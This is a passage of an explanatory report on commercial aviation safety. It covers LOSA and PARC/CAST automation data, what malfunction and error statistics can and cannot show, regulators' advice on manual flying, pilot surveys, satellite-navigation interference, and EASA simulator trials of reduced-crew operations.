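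LOSA can measure how often a problem comes up on flights that end well, because nobody picks the flights for their outcome. Pilots' voluntary incident reports can't provide that rate, because pilots decide which events to report.

### The 2013 study

A working group of regulators, manufacturers, airlines, pilots and researchers put LOSA results next to accident reports in a study of flight-deck automation. The study, PARC/CAST (2013), is known by the initials of the two US committees that set the group up. It updated the FAA's 1996 report on automated cockpits and drew on five main sources:

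| Source | Amount | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| LOSA | 9,155 flights worldwide, and over 2,200 written accounts | How often problems occur on ordinary flights |
| Voluntary US incident reports | 734 | What pilots and controllers intended and understood |
| Major incidents with a formal investigation | 20 | Serious trouble that did not become an accident |
| Accidents | 26 | Detailed reconstruction of what went wrong |
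| Interviews | 11 operators, 6 manufacturers, 1 training organisation | Experience and concerns within the industry |

The group chose only accidents and incidents that involved control of the aircraft's path or speed, so it warned that its percentages do not describe accidents in general.

### Trouble on flights that ended well

Malfunctions were a threat on 20% of the LOSA flights, and bad weather on almost 60%. Only one flight in ten followed the plan the crew had originally entered in the FMS.

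Radar and other tracking data show a similar pattern. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a NASA report (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019), describes an analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 US airports. Only 12.4% stayed within a mile of the published arrival route and within 300 feet of its altitude limits. Controllers' shortcuts may explain many of the deviations from the route and storms may explain others, but the tracks alone don't show why a flight deviated.

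LOSA observers also recorded what crews did after an unstable approach, in which the aircraft is not at the right speed, on the right path or properly set up for landing. Airlines generally tell pilots to go around in that case, but only 3% of crews did. 87% landed within all the normal limits, and 10% landed safely but exceeded some limit, for example by touching down slightly too far down the runway. Of the crews that went around, 98% exceeded a limit while doing so, such as the maximum speed for the flaps. The pilots who continued may have judged their situation well. But one bad landing among thousands is enough to cause an overrun, so a high share of good landings does not show that continuing was the safer choice.

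Pilots also made mistakes with the automation, nearly half of them during the descent, approach and landing. Crews caught and dealt with 52% of these errors before they had any consequences. In all, 63% had no consequences, and the other 37% were associated with a further error or an undesired aircraft state. Pilots made these errors themselves, so not all the caught errors should be counted as flights that pilots saved from the automation. Removing pilots from the aircraft would change this problem but not eliminate it, because someone on the ground would still have to enter the route correctly.

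The written accounts suggest that good crews avoided mode confusion mainly by thinking ahead about what a mode would do, and less by reading out and cross-checking each change as the procedures required. Some switched the autopilot on early when they saw a busy period coming. Of the accounts that rated a crew's use of automation during descent and landing as outstanding, 59% described a problem the crew had avoided, such as ending up too high or too fast. Following the standard procedures was rarely part of the explanation for a crew's success. Knowledge of the aircraft and a briefing that went beyond the required minimum mattered more.

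### The accident figures

Pilots look much worse in the 26 accidents. Investigators identified a manual handling error in over 60% of them, such as a wrong response to a stall or a failure to take control after the autopilot disconnected. In over half, the pilots were out of the control loop, meaning they had become onlookers and were not ready to take over. In about a quarter, they trusted the automation too much. The group recommended that pilots get more practice in manual flying partly because of these accidents.

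PARC/CAST also puts mode selection errors at 27%, which would be seven accidents, but elsewhere in the study the group says it found such errors in only two. Mode confusion is well documented in individual accidents, but the 27% should not carry much weight.

These figures are compatible with those from ordinary flights because they measure something different. Suppose pilots make a handling error on 100,000 of every million flights, and one of those 100,000 crashes as a result. If there are no other accidents, every accident involves a handling error, but the other 99,999 flights with such an error end safely. Estimating how dangerous an error is requires knowing how common it is on flights that do not crash, which LOSA is designed to measure.

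PARC/CAST reports that malfunctions were a factor in 15% of the accidents and a threat on 20% of the ordinary flights. It is very unlikely that malfunctions make a crash less likely, and the difference could instead come from how they were counted. LOSA observers counted any malfunction that complicated the flight, but accident investigators counted only those that contributed to the accident. The difference could also be due to chance, because the 15% is only four accidents out of 26. Even if the 26 had been a random selection, that would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 4% to 35%.

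Still, malfunctions were not much more common in the accidents than on ordinary flights. Either most malfunctions are harmless, or many are dangerous and crews handle them very well. The two percentages don't show which is closer to the truth, and the case for pilots as the fallback depends heavily on the answer.

### What a malfunction on one flight in five means

The 20% figure has become a popular argument for pilots. Holbrook (2019) used it in a thought experiment in *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*. Airlines made about 244 million jet flights between 2007 and 2016, so if crews managed a malfunction on 20% of them, they did so about 48.8 million times. There were 388 accidents in the same period. If human error played a part in 80% of them, a common estimate, it contributed to about 310. On these assumptions, pilots managed about 157,000 malfunctions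 for every accident involving human error.

Holbrook argued, fairly, that the industry studies the 310 accidents closely and hardly looks at the 48.8 million other flights. But others have given the 48.8 million figure a stronger meaning when repeating it. PARC/CAST had called malfunctions a threat on 20% of flights. The NASA report described them as malfunctions "requiring flight crew intervention". An opinion article in Aviation Week later used the estimate to claim that pilots had kept flights safe from malfunctions nearly 49 million times.

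Nobody has measured how many flights would crash without pilots, and the figure of one flight in five does not estimate that number. Airliners carry spares of their important systems. When a generator fails, for example, another normally takes over its load, and the crew then reads the checklist, considers whether to continue and perhaps tells the airline's engineers. LOSA would record a threat that the crew managed, although the aircraft was never close to crashing.

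The ratio of 157,000 to one is also lopsided because it includes every malfunction that pilots managed, however minor, but includes pilots' errors only when they contributed to an accident. LOSA observers saw many errors on flights that ended safely, and a fair comparison would include those too. A better comparison would leave out the trivial cases on both sides and compare crashes that pilots prevented with crashes that pilots caused. These are the quantities *fs* and *e* in the formula given earlier, and neither can be determined from a count of malfunctions.

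### Routine adjustment and rescue

Much of what observers record is routine adjustment. In a typical case, which a pilot described in a NASA survey, the aircraft was following the radio beam to the runway with its flaps partly extended when the controller asked for 10 knots more speed and a descent of 3,000 feet a minute. The pilot partly retracted the flaps and took the automation out of approach mode.

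This took skill, and no present-day autopilot would have done it unprompted. But the aircraft had no faults, and the pilot needed only a few known quantities, such as the distance to the runway and the maximum speed for each flap setting. The pilot could also have refused the request. Engineers could plausibly automate the task if the system received the controller's instruction in a form it could process.

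A rescue requires someone to find a way out of a situation for which the prepared responses do not work. The crew of Qantas 32, for instance, had to decide which checklist steps the wing damage had made dangerous. Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj (2023), in *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation*, a study for the FAA, similarly distinguish coping with everyday variation from recognising that a procedure no longer fits, and from inventing a solution to a new problem by trial and error. They examined 14 accidents in which crews had prevented a worse outcome, and concluded that pilots will probably still be needed to deal with hidden faults and many alarms at once. They picked the cases because the crews had done well, so the study cannot show how often crews succeed.

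A routine task can have stakes as high as a rescue. Pilots steer around thunderstorms every day using weather radar, and flying into one can destroy an aircraft. An automated replacement would have to learn to avoid storms before it carried passengers. Once it had, the number of storms pilots used to avoid would no longer be a reason to keep pilots, but the number of rescues they perform would still be one, unless the automation could perform those too.

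Learning the routine tasks would still be a large job, partly because many of them involve other people. *The “Good” Pilot* (Holder, 2025), which draws on observation of flights at airlines on several continents, describes pilots as the point where the work of everyone involved in a flight comes together. It describes their ways of coping with a complicated flight as mostly nontechnical. A system that flew perfectly would not replace this work unless it could also sort out a misunderstanding with a controller or the ground crew.

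Pilots' routine adjustments can also keep bad designs in service. PARC/CAST noted that some holding patterns stored in FMS databases are wrong and that pilots are expected to check them. As long as they do, there is little pressure to correct the database. Boeing also relied on pilots to make up for a bad design, far more dangerously, when it expected them to counter MCAS on the 737 MAX.

### NASA's search for what pilots do right

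LOSA observers have detailed codes for threats and errors, but they can describe what crews do well only in free text. To find better sources of information on what crews do well, Holbrook and colleagues interviewed 21 airline pilots between flights and asked each to describe a particular event that had not gone to plan. They sorted the answers into four abilities: anticipating, monitoring, responding and learning. The pilots described listening to the radio calls of aircraft ahead, preparing for a different runway in case they needed it, and delaying a decision until they knew more.

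The team also interviewed 12 air traffic controllers. All had filed safety reports, but none had used one to describe what went well. They said adapting to small disruptions was "what they get paid to do", which helps explain why records of good performance are so scarce.

Interviews depend on memory, so the researchers looked for the same behaviour in flight recorder data. They took 500 flights that had been too fast at 1,000 feet above the ground on approach, and 500 that had not. They trained a machine-learning program to recognise the conditions that tended to come before the excessive speed. Then they searched the 500 normal flights for moments when the program calculated a high risk that later fell.

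In one example, the speed selected for the automation was unusually high. Someone reset it, the nose rose slightly, and the aircraft slowed down in time. In another, the aircraft was descending steeply and picking up speed until the pilot reduced the rate of descent. The method can find corrections that no accident or incident report would mention. These corrections were not rescues, though, because being too fast at 1,000 feet is a warning sign that rarely leads to a crash. In the first example, the pilots may have been correcting a speed they had chosen themselves, but the recorder does not store their reasons.

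Researchers can use surveys to ask pilots about those reasons. For *The contribution of pilots to resilience in normal operations* (2024), Billman, Hobbs and colleagues asked 90 Boeing 737 pilots about the descent and landing of their most recent flight. About 21% said that it had not been a textbook flight and that they had needed to think beyond the standard procedures. That is much lower than the nine in ten flights that LOSA observers saw depart from the original plan, but most changes of plan have a standard response. The 21% also includes some minor events, such as one pilot's report of a surprising answer from flight attendants to a question about turbulence.

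Of the 90 pilots, 65 were check captains, who assess other pilots. Only about 22% of the check captains invited replied. The researchers suspected that some answers repeated what pilots had learned in training courses. They thought such surveys might be better for starting discussions than for measuring performance.

Newer work uses language models to search far larger collections of text. Matthews (2025), in *Uncovering Resilient Behavior in the Aviation Safety Reporting System*, used a small open model to look for the same four abilities in voluntary US incident reports, of which there are more than 2 million. Communication came up throughout the reports. Airline crews emphasized following procedures and checklists more, while private pilots described more problem solving.

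This does not necessarily contradict the LOSA accounts, in which procedures rarely explained an outstanding performance. Matthews compared airline pilots with private pilots, who have fewer written procedures to follow, while the LOSA observers compared airline crews with one another. Pilots writing to a safety office also have a reason to mention that they followed the rules, and a model instructed to look for good behaviour is likely to find some. The method is promising for sorting reports, but counting how often a behaviour appears in them does not measure how often it happens in flight.

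Controlled simulator flights avoid some of these problems. Fettrow, Stephens and colleagues (2025) released recordings of airline pilots in a simulator so that other researchers could try to measure how pilots adapt (*Human Contributions to Safety Data Testbed Flight Simulation Study*). Several airlines, including American, Southwest, Japan Airlines and Cathay Pacific, now have their own programmes for learning from normal flights.

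### Jammed and false navigation signals

The threat from interference with satellite navigation has grown rapidly since the 2013 study. Satellite signals are very weak when they reach an aircraft, so a transmitter on the ground can overpower them. Jamming blocks the signals with noise, so the receiver loses its position, while spoofing replaces them with counterfeits that make it calculate a wrong position that looks valid. Much of this interference comes from armed forces trying to disrupt drones and missiles, and it affects passing airliners too. IATA's count of false signals has risen steeply, perhaps partly because pilots have become more likely to report them.

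Jamming is usually easier to deal with than a false satellite position, because the crew can see that the signal has gone. A false position may go unnoticed at first and spread to the FMS, the map display and the terrain warning system. Pilots can then hear an urgent "pull up" warning while cruising far above any mountain. They have to check the displayed position against other sources, such as ground radio beacons or the inertial units, which track the aircraft's movements without an outside signal. If the satellite position is wrong, they can stop using it where the aircraft allows, and ask a controller for headings.

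The false terrain alarms may be the most dangerous effect. Terrain warnings work only if pilots react at once, and a crew that has heard several false alarms may hesitate at a real one. Earlier crews similarly dismissed the stall warning when ice blocked their speed probes.

So far, pilots have mostly managed this interference through routine adjustments, and automation could take over much of this work. Software can compare the satellite position with the inertial one and reject a sudden jump of 50 miles, but a false position that drifts slowly is harder to catch. Spoofing also differs from an ordinary fault because the people behind it can change their method when receivers get better at resisting it.

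The pilots' own backup for satellite navigation is not very reliable either. PARC/CAST expected some routes based on ground beacons to remain in case satellite navigation failed, but also recommended phasing out those of little use. Many of the 747 pilots in the experiment by Casner's team also struggled to navigate by beacon.

### What an observer in the cockpit can miss

Pilots probably behave better with an observer sitting behind them. They may skip fewer checks and chat less, so LOSA could underestimate how many errors crews make. But the effect cannot be overwhelming, because observers rated 36% of crews as poor or marginal at monitoring and cross-checking even on flights with no recorded automation error.

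Observers from different airlines apply different standards when they give those ratings, and PARC/CAST found that some had rated a crew outstanding before departure merely for following the procedures. The categories are also very broad. "Adverse weather" covers thunderstorms, icing, turbulence and poor visibility of any severity, so the figure of almost 60% includes conditions that were mildly inconvenient as well as ones that were dangerous.

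Rescues are also too rare for a study of this size to show how often they happen. The two sets of invented numbers used earlier gave the same accident rate, but in the first, 100 flights per million would end fatally without the crew's help, and in the second, only 0.1 would. In the first case, 9,155 flights would include about one such flight on average, with a 40% chance of including none. In the second, the chance of seeing at least one would be about 1 in 1,100. A LOSA with no rescues would therefore be compatible with either set of numbers.

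Ten million flights, roughly the number in the analysis of arrival routes, would include about 1,000 such flights in the first case and one in the second. That would be enough to tell the two cases apart if the recordings were labeled to show which flights these were, but they aren't, because every flight had pilots on board. For each suspicious flight, someone would have to work out what the automation would have done if the crew had not intervened.

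## Regulators' push for more manual flying, and whether pilots do it

Since 2013 regulators have pressed airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, though no one had first measured how many flights crews save. They acted because handling errors kept appearing in accident reviews and because experts feared that unused skills would fade. Almost everything they issued was advice. The main exception is a US rule on training for stalls and upsets, which are unsafe attitudes or speeds that can lead to loss of control. Neither the FAA nor EASA sets a minimum amount of hand-flying on passenger flights.

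| Measure | Date | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| FAA safety alert, SAFO 13002 | January 2013 | Advice |
| EASA bulletin on manual flight | April 2013, revised June 2025 | Advice |
| US rule on pilot training, including stalls and upsets | November 2013 | Law, with a deadline in 2019 |
| FAA safety alert, SAFO 17007 | May 2017 | Advice |
| FAA circular, AC 120-123 | November 2022 | Advice on how to meet existing law |

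### The first alert, the training rule and the audit

The push began in the United States when the FAA sent airlines a one-page alert, *Manual Flight Operations* (2013). The agency had analysed data from ordinary flights, incidents and accidents and found an increase in manual handling errors, though it gave no figures. It asked airlines to let pilots practise flying by hand when the workload was low, and to keep the autopilot for busy periods and for procedures that require it.

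The FAA also suggested practising outside the high-altitude airspace where jets usually cruise. Aircraft there fly only 1,000 feet above one another, and airlines have to use the autopilot. Pilots therefore have almost no chance on passenger flights to practise flying manually at cruising altitude, as the crew of Air France 447 suddenly had to do at 35,000 feet.

Later in 2013, the PARC/CAST group used its first recommendation to ask the FAA to develop standards and guidance for manual flying. These would cover opportunities to practise, training and checking, and airline policies for each aircraft type.

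That November the FAA published a rule that made some manual training compulsory. US airline pilots now have to practise flying just above stalling speed, recovering from stalls and upsets, flying without reliable airspeed readings, and recovering from a bounced landing. They must also fly a departure and an arrival by hand. They have to do the most extreme exercises, such as full stalls, in a full flight simulator. The exercises on stalls and unreliable airspeed address weaknesses that the Air France 447 investigation exposed.

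The US transport department's internal watchdog, the DOT Office of Inspector General, then examined the effect of the first alert in *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016). Its auditors picked nine of 81 airlines at random and interviewed their managers. They found that the FAA did not know whether hand-flying had increased. Only two of the nine airlines analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot, and two discouraged hand-flying in normal conditions. One of the airlines that discouraged it restricted it to "low-threat" environments, which resembled the FAA's own advice, but its managers said their pilots rarely or never flew in such environments.

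Simulator sessions did not reliably make up for this. None of the initial training programmes the auditors reviewed specified how much time pilots should spend hand-flying. One pilot who tested others on the FAA's behalf said most of them switched on the autopilot as soon as they could, to reduce the chance of a mistake in a graded exercise.

Other FAA work was reducing pilots' opportunities to practise flying by hand. The agency had introduced more than 1,550 procedures that make better use of crowded airspace by having aircraft follow precise routes using advanced automation.

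The auditors recommended standards for judging whether pilots received enough manual training. The FAA agreed and said its 2013 rule dealt with the matter. The auditors left the recommendation open because the FAA had not explained how it knew the new exercises would be enough.

ACT ARC, an industry committee that advises the FAA on airline training, said in *Recommendation 16-9* that pilots should practice manual flying beyond the first and last 1,000 feet of a flight. It opposed quotas such as ten hours a month because it knew of no evidence for any particular target. The FAA repeated most of this advice in its second alert, *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017). The alert suggested that pilots at least periodically hand-fly a whole departure and arrival, and potentially a whole flight.

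### What the 2022 circular recommends

The FAA's most detailed advice is its 2022 circular *Flightpath Management* (AC 120-123), which it lists as active. The circular describes one acceptable way to meet the legal training requirements, but airlines may propose another. Some passages use "must", including the one about being able to hand-fly an entire flight, but the FAA states at the start that the circular does not have the force of law.

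The FAA wants pilots to hand-fly when the workload is low and the weather is suitable. It repeats the 2017 advice about hand-flying whole departures, arrivals and flights. It also encourages them to practise with only part of the automation off. This fits the results of Casner's team, whose 747 pilots had the most trouble in that condition.

Pilots should leave the autopilot on where a procedure requires it for precision. Otherwise the captain should decide case by case, after considering:

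- the weather, the terrain and the time of day
- how tired and how experienced the crew is
- how busy the airspace is and how demanding the controllers' instructions are
- any faults on the aircraft

The FAA advises airlines not to replace this judgement with blanket rules, such as a ban on hand-flying at night. It also repeats the advice against quotas that lack scientific support.

An airline's written policy should identify suitable opportunities for practice and explain how pilots can regain their skills after an absence. On long flights with extra pilots, some pilots may seldom take off or land, so the airline should make sure each of them regularly flies from a control seat. Airlines should also formally assess the risks they find in data such as training results, LOSA and flight recordings.

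The FAA wants these policies to start from the aircraft's path rather than the automation, an idea that came from ACT ARC's *Recommendation 16-10*. In 2013, the PARC/CAST group had found that airlines' policies focused on how to use the automated systems. ACT ARC warned that such policies could lead pilots to think the systems were responsible for the aircraft's path.

The circular also calls for less predictable training. Pilots know some hand-flown exercises, such as an approach with one engine out, so well that the results may not reveal their real skill. The FAA suggests adding surprises, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out with no flight director, autothrottle or guidance from controllers. Other suggested exercises include flight-control faults and the loss of all engines. The FAA counts thinking as part of manual flying because it found that handling errors in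 abnormal events were often related to weak thinking skills. The advice on unpredictable training has better experimental support than the advice on passenger flights, since Landman's team showed that pilots recover less well from a stall they do not expect.

### Europe and ICAO

EASA is more cautious about practice with passengers on board. In *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a revision of a 2013 bulletin, the agency notes that the FAA's circular raises the possibility of extensive hand-flying on normal flights, and responds that airlines should carefully assess the conditions for it. EASA encourages hand-flying in training and, "when feasible", on passenger flights. It decided that the problem did not justify a safety directive, which would have been binding.

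European airlines can therefore keep very different policies. According to EASA, some require full automation except at take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude.

ICAO's 2014 manual on upset training includes recommendations on manual handling. The United States told ICAO's assembly about its draft circular in *Update on U.S. Flight Path Management Advisory Circular* (2022), but it only invited other countries to consider the document and did not ask them to adopt anything.

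### How often pilots fly by hand

Flight recordings are the most reliable measure of hand-flying. *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), from ICAO's regional safety group for the Americas (RASG-PA), reports that pilots at three large airlines flew by hand for less than five minutes per flight on average. At that rate, a pilot would need more than 120 flights to build up ten hours. Hand-flying was still brief at these airlines years after the first alert, but without an earlier figure for the same airlines, it is unclear whether it had increased.

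IATA's 2020 survey shows how much pilots differ. The association sent it to more than 8,000 people in the industry and received 5,650 replies, but did not explain how it chose the recipients. Only 224 respondents said they were based in North America, so the results are weak evidence about airlines the FAA regulates. Many respondents also skipped the later questions, and those who continued may have cared more about hand-flying.

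IATA asked pilots how often they flew an approach with the autopilot, autothrottle and flight director all off, and 53% of the 3,113 who answered said never. On a similar question, 16% of respondents said they flew every approach with the autopilot off, though some may have meant only the last 1,000 feet. Only 168 of 3,778 pilots had recent experience of hand-flying in high-altitude cruise.

In December 2025 Halldale reported on a newer survey, which covered managers rather than ordinary pilots. Sunjoo Advani's company, International Development of Technology, had questioned heads of training, training managers and chief pilots at 23 airlines worldwide (22 elsewhere in the article). Four airlines (about 17%) limited manual practice to simulators. All the European airlines said their pilots practised both in simulators and on passenger flights. Seven airlines (about 30%) admitted to knowing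 little about how well their pilots could fly by hand.

Halldale did not report how the company chose the airlines or how many were European, so "all the European airlines" may mean only a few. Managers also have a reason to make their airline look good. Every European airline claimed to know how proficient its pilots were, but Advani questioned some of those answers.

### What stops them

IATA asked its respondents to rank the causes of declining manual skills. The most common first choice was company policies that favour automation, at 35% (IATA printed 5.25%, but the number of replies shows that this is a misprint). Another 23% ranked lack of practice first, and 17% ranked fatigue first. Only 2% chose poor teamwork, such as a captain who will not let the first officer practise.

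Policies varied greatly by region. Among European respondents, 57% said their airline allowed and supported hand-flying without limitations, compared with 13% in the Middle East and North Africa. Some airlines required the flight director to stay on throughout the flight, which ruled out raw-data practice.

Flight-data monitoring can discourage pilots from hand-flying even where written policy permits it. Airlines use software to search each flight's recordings for deviations beyond set limits, such as too much speed on approach, so a slip that no passenger notices can lead to a call from the safety department. Some of IATA's respondents mentioned warning letters and even dismissals, and one described the incentive as "Better to stay out of trouble and under the radar". The managers in the 2025 survey also reported that pilots feared showing up in the data. These comments are evidence of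 fear at several airlines, but not of how often airlines punish anyone.

Pilots also have sound reasons for leaving the autopilot on. When asked when they would avoid hand-flying, IATA's respondents mentioned bad weather 1,620 times, poor visibility 1,417 times, traffic 700 times and fatigue 567 times. The FAA tells pilots to consider similar factors. But a pilot who follows this advice and mostly flies long night duties into busy airports may rarely find a suitable flight to hand-fly.

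According to a comment in the 2025 survey, inexperienced pilots practise manual flying less than experienced ones, although they have the most to learn.

### Whether pilots trust their skills

Most pilots think they fly well by hand. Of the 3,358 who rated themselves for IATA, 68% chose "good" or "very good" and under 4% chose "weak" or "insufficient". IATA noted that instructors' grades from simulator sessions were lower. Gillen's experiment had found a similar gap between pilots' confidence and their grades.

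Pilots were less confident about the emergencies in which they may have to take over. In the same group, 45% felt less competent at handling failures that affect the flight controls and 32% at flying fast at high altitude, compared with 9% for basic control of pitch and thrust. Manual training rarely covers high-altitude flying. Of 3,058 pilots, 95% said their manual training covered approaches and go-arounds, but only 18% said it covered cruise. Most respondents (92%) also wanted more emphasis on unexpected changes from automatic to manual flight.

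Of the pilots IATA surveyed, 37% had at some time been reluctant to disconnect the autopilot. Their reasons included poor skills, fatigue, weather and company policy. If they lost track of the situation with the autopilot on, 79% said they would keep the automation engaged until they understood what was happening. Nearly all of this group wanted to reduce their workload, and only 6% cited a lack of confidence in their hand-flying.

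Keeping the automation on makes sense when it is flying the aircraft correctly, as it was for much of Qantas 32, but is dangerous when the pilots have misunderstood the automation. On China Airlines 140, the first officer pushed against an autopilot that he needed to disconnect.

### Practising with passengers on board

Hand-flying on a passenger flight adds a little risk now to reduce a rarer risk later. The pilot flying has less attention to spare, and the pilot monitoring has more to do. In IATA's survey, 82% of those who answered said hand-flying affected how the crew worked together, and many described a heavier workload and weaker monitoring.

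IATA's respondents rarely blamed hand-flying for their unstable approaches, and several blamed poor monitoring of the automation. This does not show that hand-flying practice is harmless, because pilots tend to hand-fly in good conditions and may prefer not to blame their own flying.

The formula given earlier shows how much extra risk would be worth accepting for regular practice. Suppose 100 flights per million depend on the crew, and practice raises the share that crews save from 99.8% to 99.9%. Practice then prevents 0.1 fatal accidents per million flights, so it is worthwhile only if it causes fewer than that. If just 0.1 flights per million depend on the crew, even an improvement from 50% to 100% prevents only 0.05 fatal accidents per million. The benefit is probably smaller in both cases, because only some rescues depend on hand-flying skill. The case for practice, like the case for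 pilots, is uncertain because nobody has measured how many flights depend on the crew.

Captains can keep the risk of manual flying low by choosing quiet airports and clear days. But those are the easiest conditions, so pilots learn less from them about flying a damaged aircraft in a storm.

Simulators let pilots practise stalls and control failures that no airline would attempt with passengers. But ACT ARC (2017) pointed out that instructors could not easily introduce realistic automation errors without the crew knowing. Advani added that simulators are forgiving and lack real weather, changing traffic, fatigue and genuine surprise. Simulator time is also scarce. In IATA's survey, pilots who commented on the amount of manual practice typically put it at about 30 minutes per session. Among respondents, 48% disagreed that simulator training could make up for a lack of hand-flying on ordinary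 flights, while 34% agreed.

It is probably best to practice some skills on passenger flights and others in the simulator. Passenger flights are well suited to scanning the instruments and flying raw-data approaches amid real traffic, which simulators reproduce poorly. Stalls, control failures and high-altitude handling belong in the simulator. More hand-flown approaches would have done little to prepare the crew of Air France 447 for what happened in cruise, so a campaign that increased only that practice would leave one of the most important gaps in pilots' training.

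EASA wants airlines to use flight-data monitoring to check whether hand-flying leads to larger or more frequent deviations. This is sensible if airlines follow IATA's recommendation not to punish pilots for small mistakes. Otherwise, pilots will leave the autopilot on, and their skills may get worse while the airline's data improves.

### Whether the push has worked

The regulators have not shown that their advice made pilots better at hand-flying or prevented accidents. They cite only evidence of a problem, such as handling errors in accidents.

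The FAA planned to ask how airlines had responded to its 2017 alert. It worked with MITRE, a research organisation, to design a survey of up to 972 people responsible for operations, safety and training at US airlines and air-taxi companies. The FAA's *Supporting Statement A*, which justified the project, called it the only effort to collect such feedback. The plan had reached the White House office that reviews federal surveys by January 2022, according to the FAA's *Survey of Industry’s Response to Safety Alert for Operators (SAFO) 17007* (2022). But the survey was about policies and procedures, so even a full set of replies could not have shown whether pilots flew better.

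Advani described recent data from a non-European airline that raise some concern about pilots' skill. After disconnecting the autopilot on approach, 25 to 30% of the pilots began using the rudder heavily. Their landings were not necessarily bad, and without earlier data from the same airline, we cannot tell whether skills were rising or falling.

A proper test would give pilots unannounced simulator exercises before and after their airline began encouraging hand-flying, and compare their results with those of pilots at an airline that kept its policy unchanged. An improvement is plausible because the experiments by Haslbeck and others linked recent practice to accuracy, but they did not test a change in airline policy.

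Accident statistics are unlikely to show whether the campaign for hand-flying works. Suppose that loss of control causes 2.5 fatal accidents a year worldwide and that better hand-flying prevents a fifth of them. Analysts would need about 140 years of records both before and after the change to have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction at the 5% significance level. If it prevented half of them, they would still need about 19 years of records before and after. Airlines also replace their aircraft and change their training over such periods, which could itself affect the accident rate. IATA's count of no loss-of-control accidents in 2025 therefore cannot show that the campaign worked.

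## Trials with fewer pilots or none

Airlines have cut cockpit crews before. Long-range airliners of the 1940s and 1950s often carried two pilots, a radio operator, a navigator and a flight engineer. Better radios and navigation instruments removed the need for the radio operator and navigator. The flight engineer, who ran the engines, fuel and electrical systems from a separate panel, remained longer.

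### From three crew to two

The US dispute over the flight engineer peaked around 1980, when manufacturers were designing larger jets for two pilots. ALPA, the main US pilots' union, wanted a third crew member. A presidential task force reported in July 1981 that two pilots could fly the new jets safely and that safety did not justify adding a third person.

By then, smaller jets such as the DC-9 and the Boeing 737 had flown with two pilots for more than a decade, and the task force found no sign in the accident records that they were less safe than jets with three. The comparison was imperfect because the aircraft and their routes differed in other ways, but it drew on many years of airline flights. No such record exists for large airliners with one pilot.

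The flight engineer's job was also easier to hand over to computers than a pilot's. Computers could run most of the engineer's panel, and the two remaining pilots could still check each other's work, and either could take over if the other fell ill. Removing one of those pilots ends both safeguards unless something else provides them.

### Two European proposals

From 2022 to 2025, EASA managed an EU-funded study of two proposals for smaller crews. The Dutch and German aerospace research centres, NLR and DLR, did most of the work.

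Under extended minimum crew operations (eMCO), one pilot flies alone in cruise while the other sleeps. Very long flights now carry three or four pilots, who take turns resting so that two are always on duty. With eMCO, two pilots could fly some of these routes. Under single-pilot operations (SiPO), one pilot flies the whole way, with no second pilot on board to call on.

European guidance already allows one pilot to fly alone while the other takes "controlled rest" in the next seat, a nap of up to 45 minutes followed by 20 minutes to wake up properly. The eMCO rest period would last two to two and a half hours, and airlines would plan on it.

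### The A320 trial

In *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of Sleep Inertia”*, Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025) tested five two-pilot crews in an Airbus A320 simulator. The pilots arrived at 3 a.m. after about three and a half hours of sleep. At 6:30 the first officer settled down to sleep in the cockpit seat while the captain flew alone.

Two crews completed the planned rest period of two and a half hours. For the other three, a controller announced after 67 minutes that the destination airport had closed, so the captain had to wake the first officer. Three minutes later an engine caught fire. The first two crews had the same fire about 40 minutes after the rest period ended.

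Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while flying alone. The study's final report gives this as 80% of crews, but five crews is a small sample. Several captains thought they had briefly nodded off, but they had slept very little, and the trial's rules kept them from using coffee or food to stay awake. No crew flew the same early-morning hours with both pilots on duty, so the trial can't show how much of the fatigue came from being alone.

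The results for the engine fire were more reassuring. Crews whose first officer had been awake for about four minutes pressed the engine's fire button after 1.0 minutes on average, compared with 0.9 minutes in the other group. They took longer to clear the fire warning, 6.1 minutes compared with 2.3, partly because one crew needed 11 minutes, but that step is not urgent. In one of the three crews, the first officer did not feel fit to act, and the captain did both jobs.

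This is weak evidence that grogginess after waking is harmless. The researchers measured speed, which grogginess affects less than it affects accuracy. The pilots whose sleep the equipment recorded were woken from light sleep in the morning, and people are usually more impaired when they wake from deep sleep or in the middle of the night. Earlier research found impairment lasting up to 35 minutes.

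Some of the captains' behaviour was harder to time. One captain deliberately worked more slowly after the airport closed, to give his colleague time to wake up, and later wondered whether such habits might lead to unsafe decisions. Others moved less or called the cabin less often, to avoid disturbing their sleeping colleague. Pilots also thought going more than two hours without a toilet break was nearly impossible, and possibly a bigger problem than fatigue.

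Fischer and colleagues wanted ten crews, each flying both versions, but recruited five in ten months of advertising. They blamed the location, the hours, the lack of pay and the fact that eMCO had become politically sensitive among pilots.

### The A350 trial

In September 2024 the project tested nine crews (18 pilots) in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes two flights that each crew made. On one, a passenger became ill, seemed to recover, and then had a heart attack. On the other, two hydraulic systems failed one after the other.

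The resting pilot was always the senior one. These pilots waited awake in a briefing room or coffee bar until their colleague called them back. To allow for grogginess, a rule barred them from touching the controls or joining in decisions for 15 minutes after the call.

Pilots flying alone handled the mechanical part of the hydraulic failures well. All nine switched off the correct pumps. One accidentally disconnected the autopilot seconds after the first failure, then reconnected it in response to the alarm. Three rated their mental workload at 8 or more out of 10 even though the autopilot was working. Several said the same failures would have been much harder to manage alone on an older Airbus.

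Decisions caused more trouble. In 8 of the 18 flights, the lone pilot began a diversion without waiting for the senior pilot to return and finish the recovery period. In four of those flights, the crew changed the decision once both pilots were on duty. One pilot had chosen Lisbon without noticing it was closed, and discovered the mistake only while explaining the plan to his colleague.

A senior pilot on another crew also picked Lisbon at first and missed the notice that it was closed, so being alone did not cause this kind of error. But it did delay the conversation in which a crew might catch it. Waiting for the captain had a drawback too. One pilot with failing hydraulics kept flying towards Iceland while he waited, which took the aircraft further from airports in Britain.

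The returning pilot broke the 15-minute rule by starting to help too early in five of the nine medical flights and six of the nine hydraulic ones. Many pilots called the rule artificial, especially for a captain who is legally responsible for the flight. But letting pilots decide when they are ready would not solve the problem, because people who have just woken judge their own grogginess poorly.

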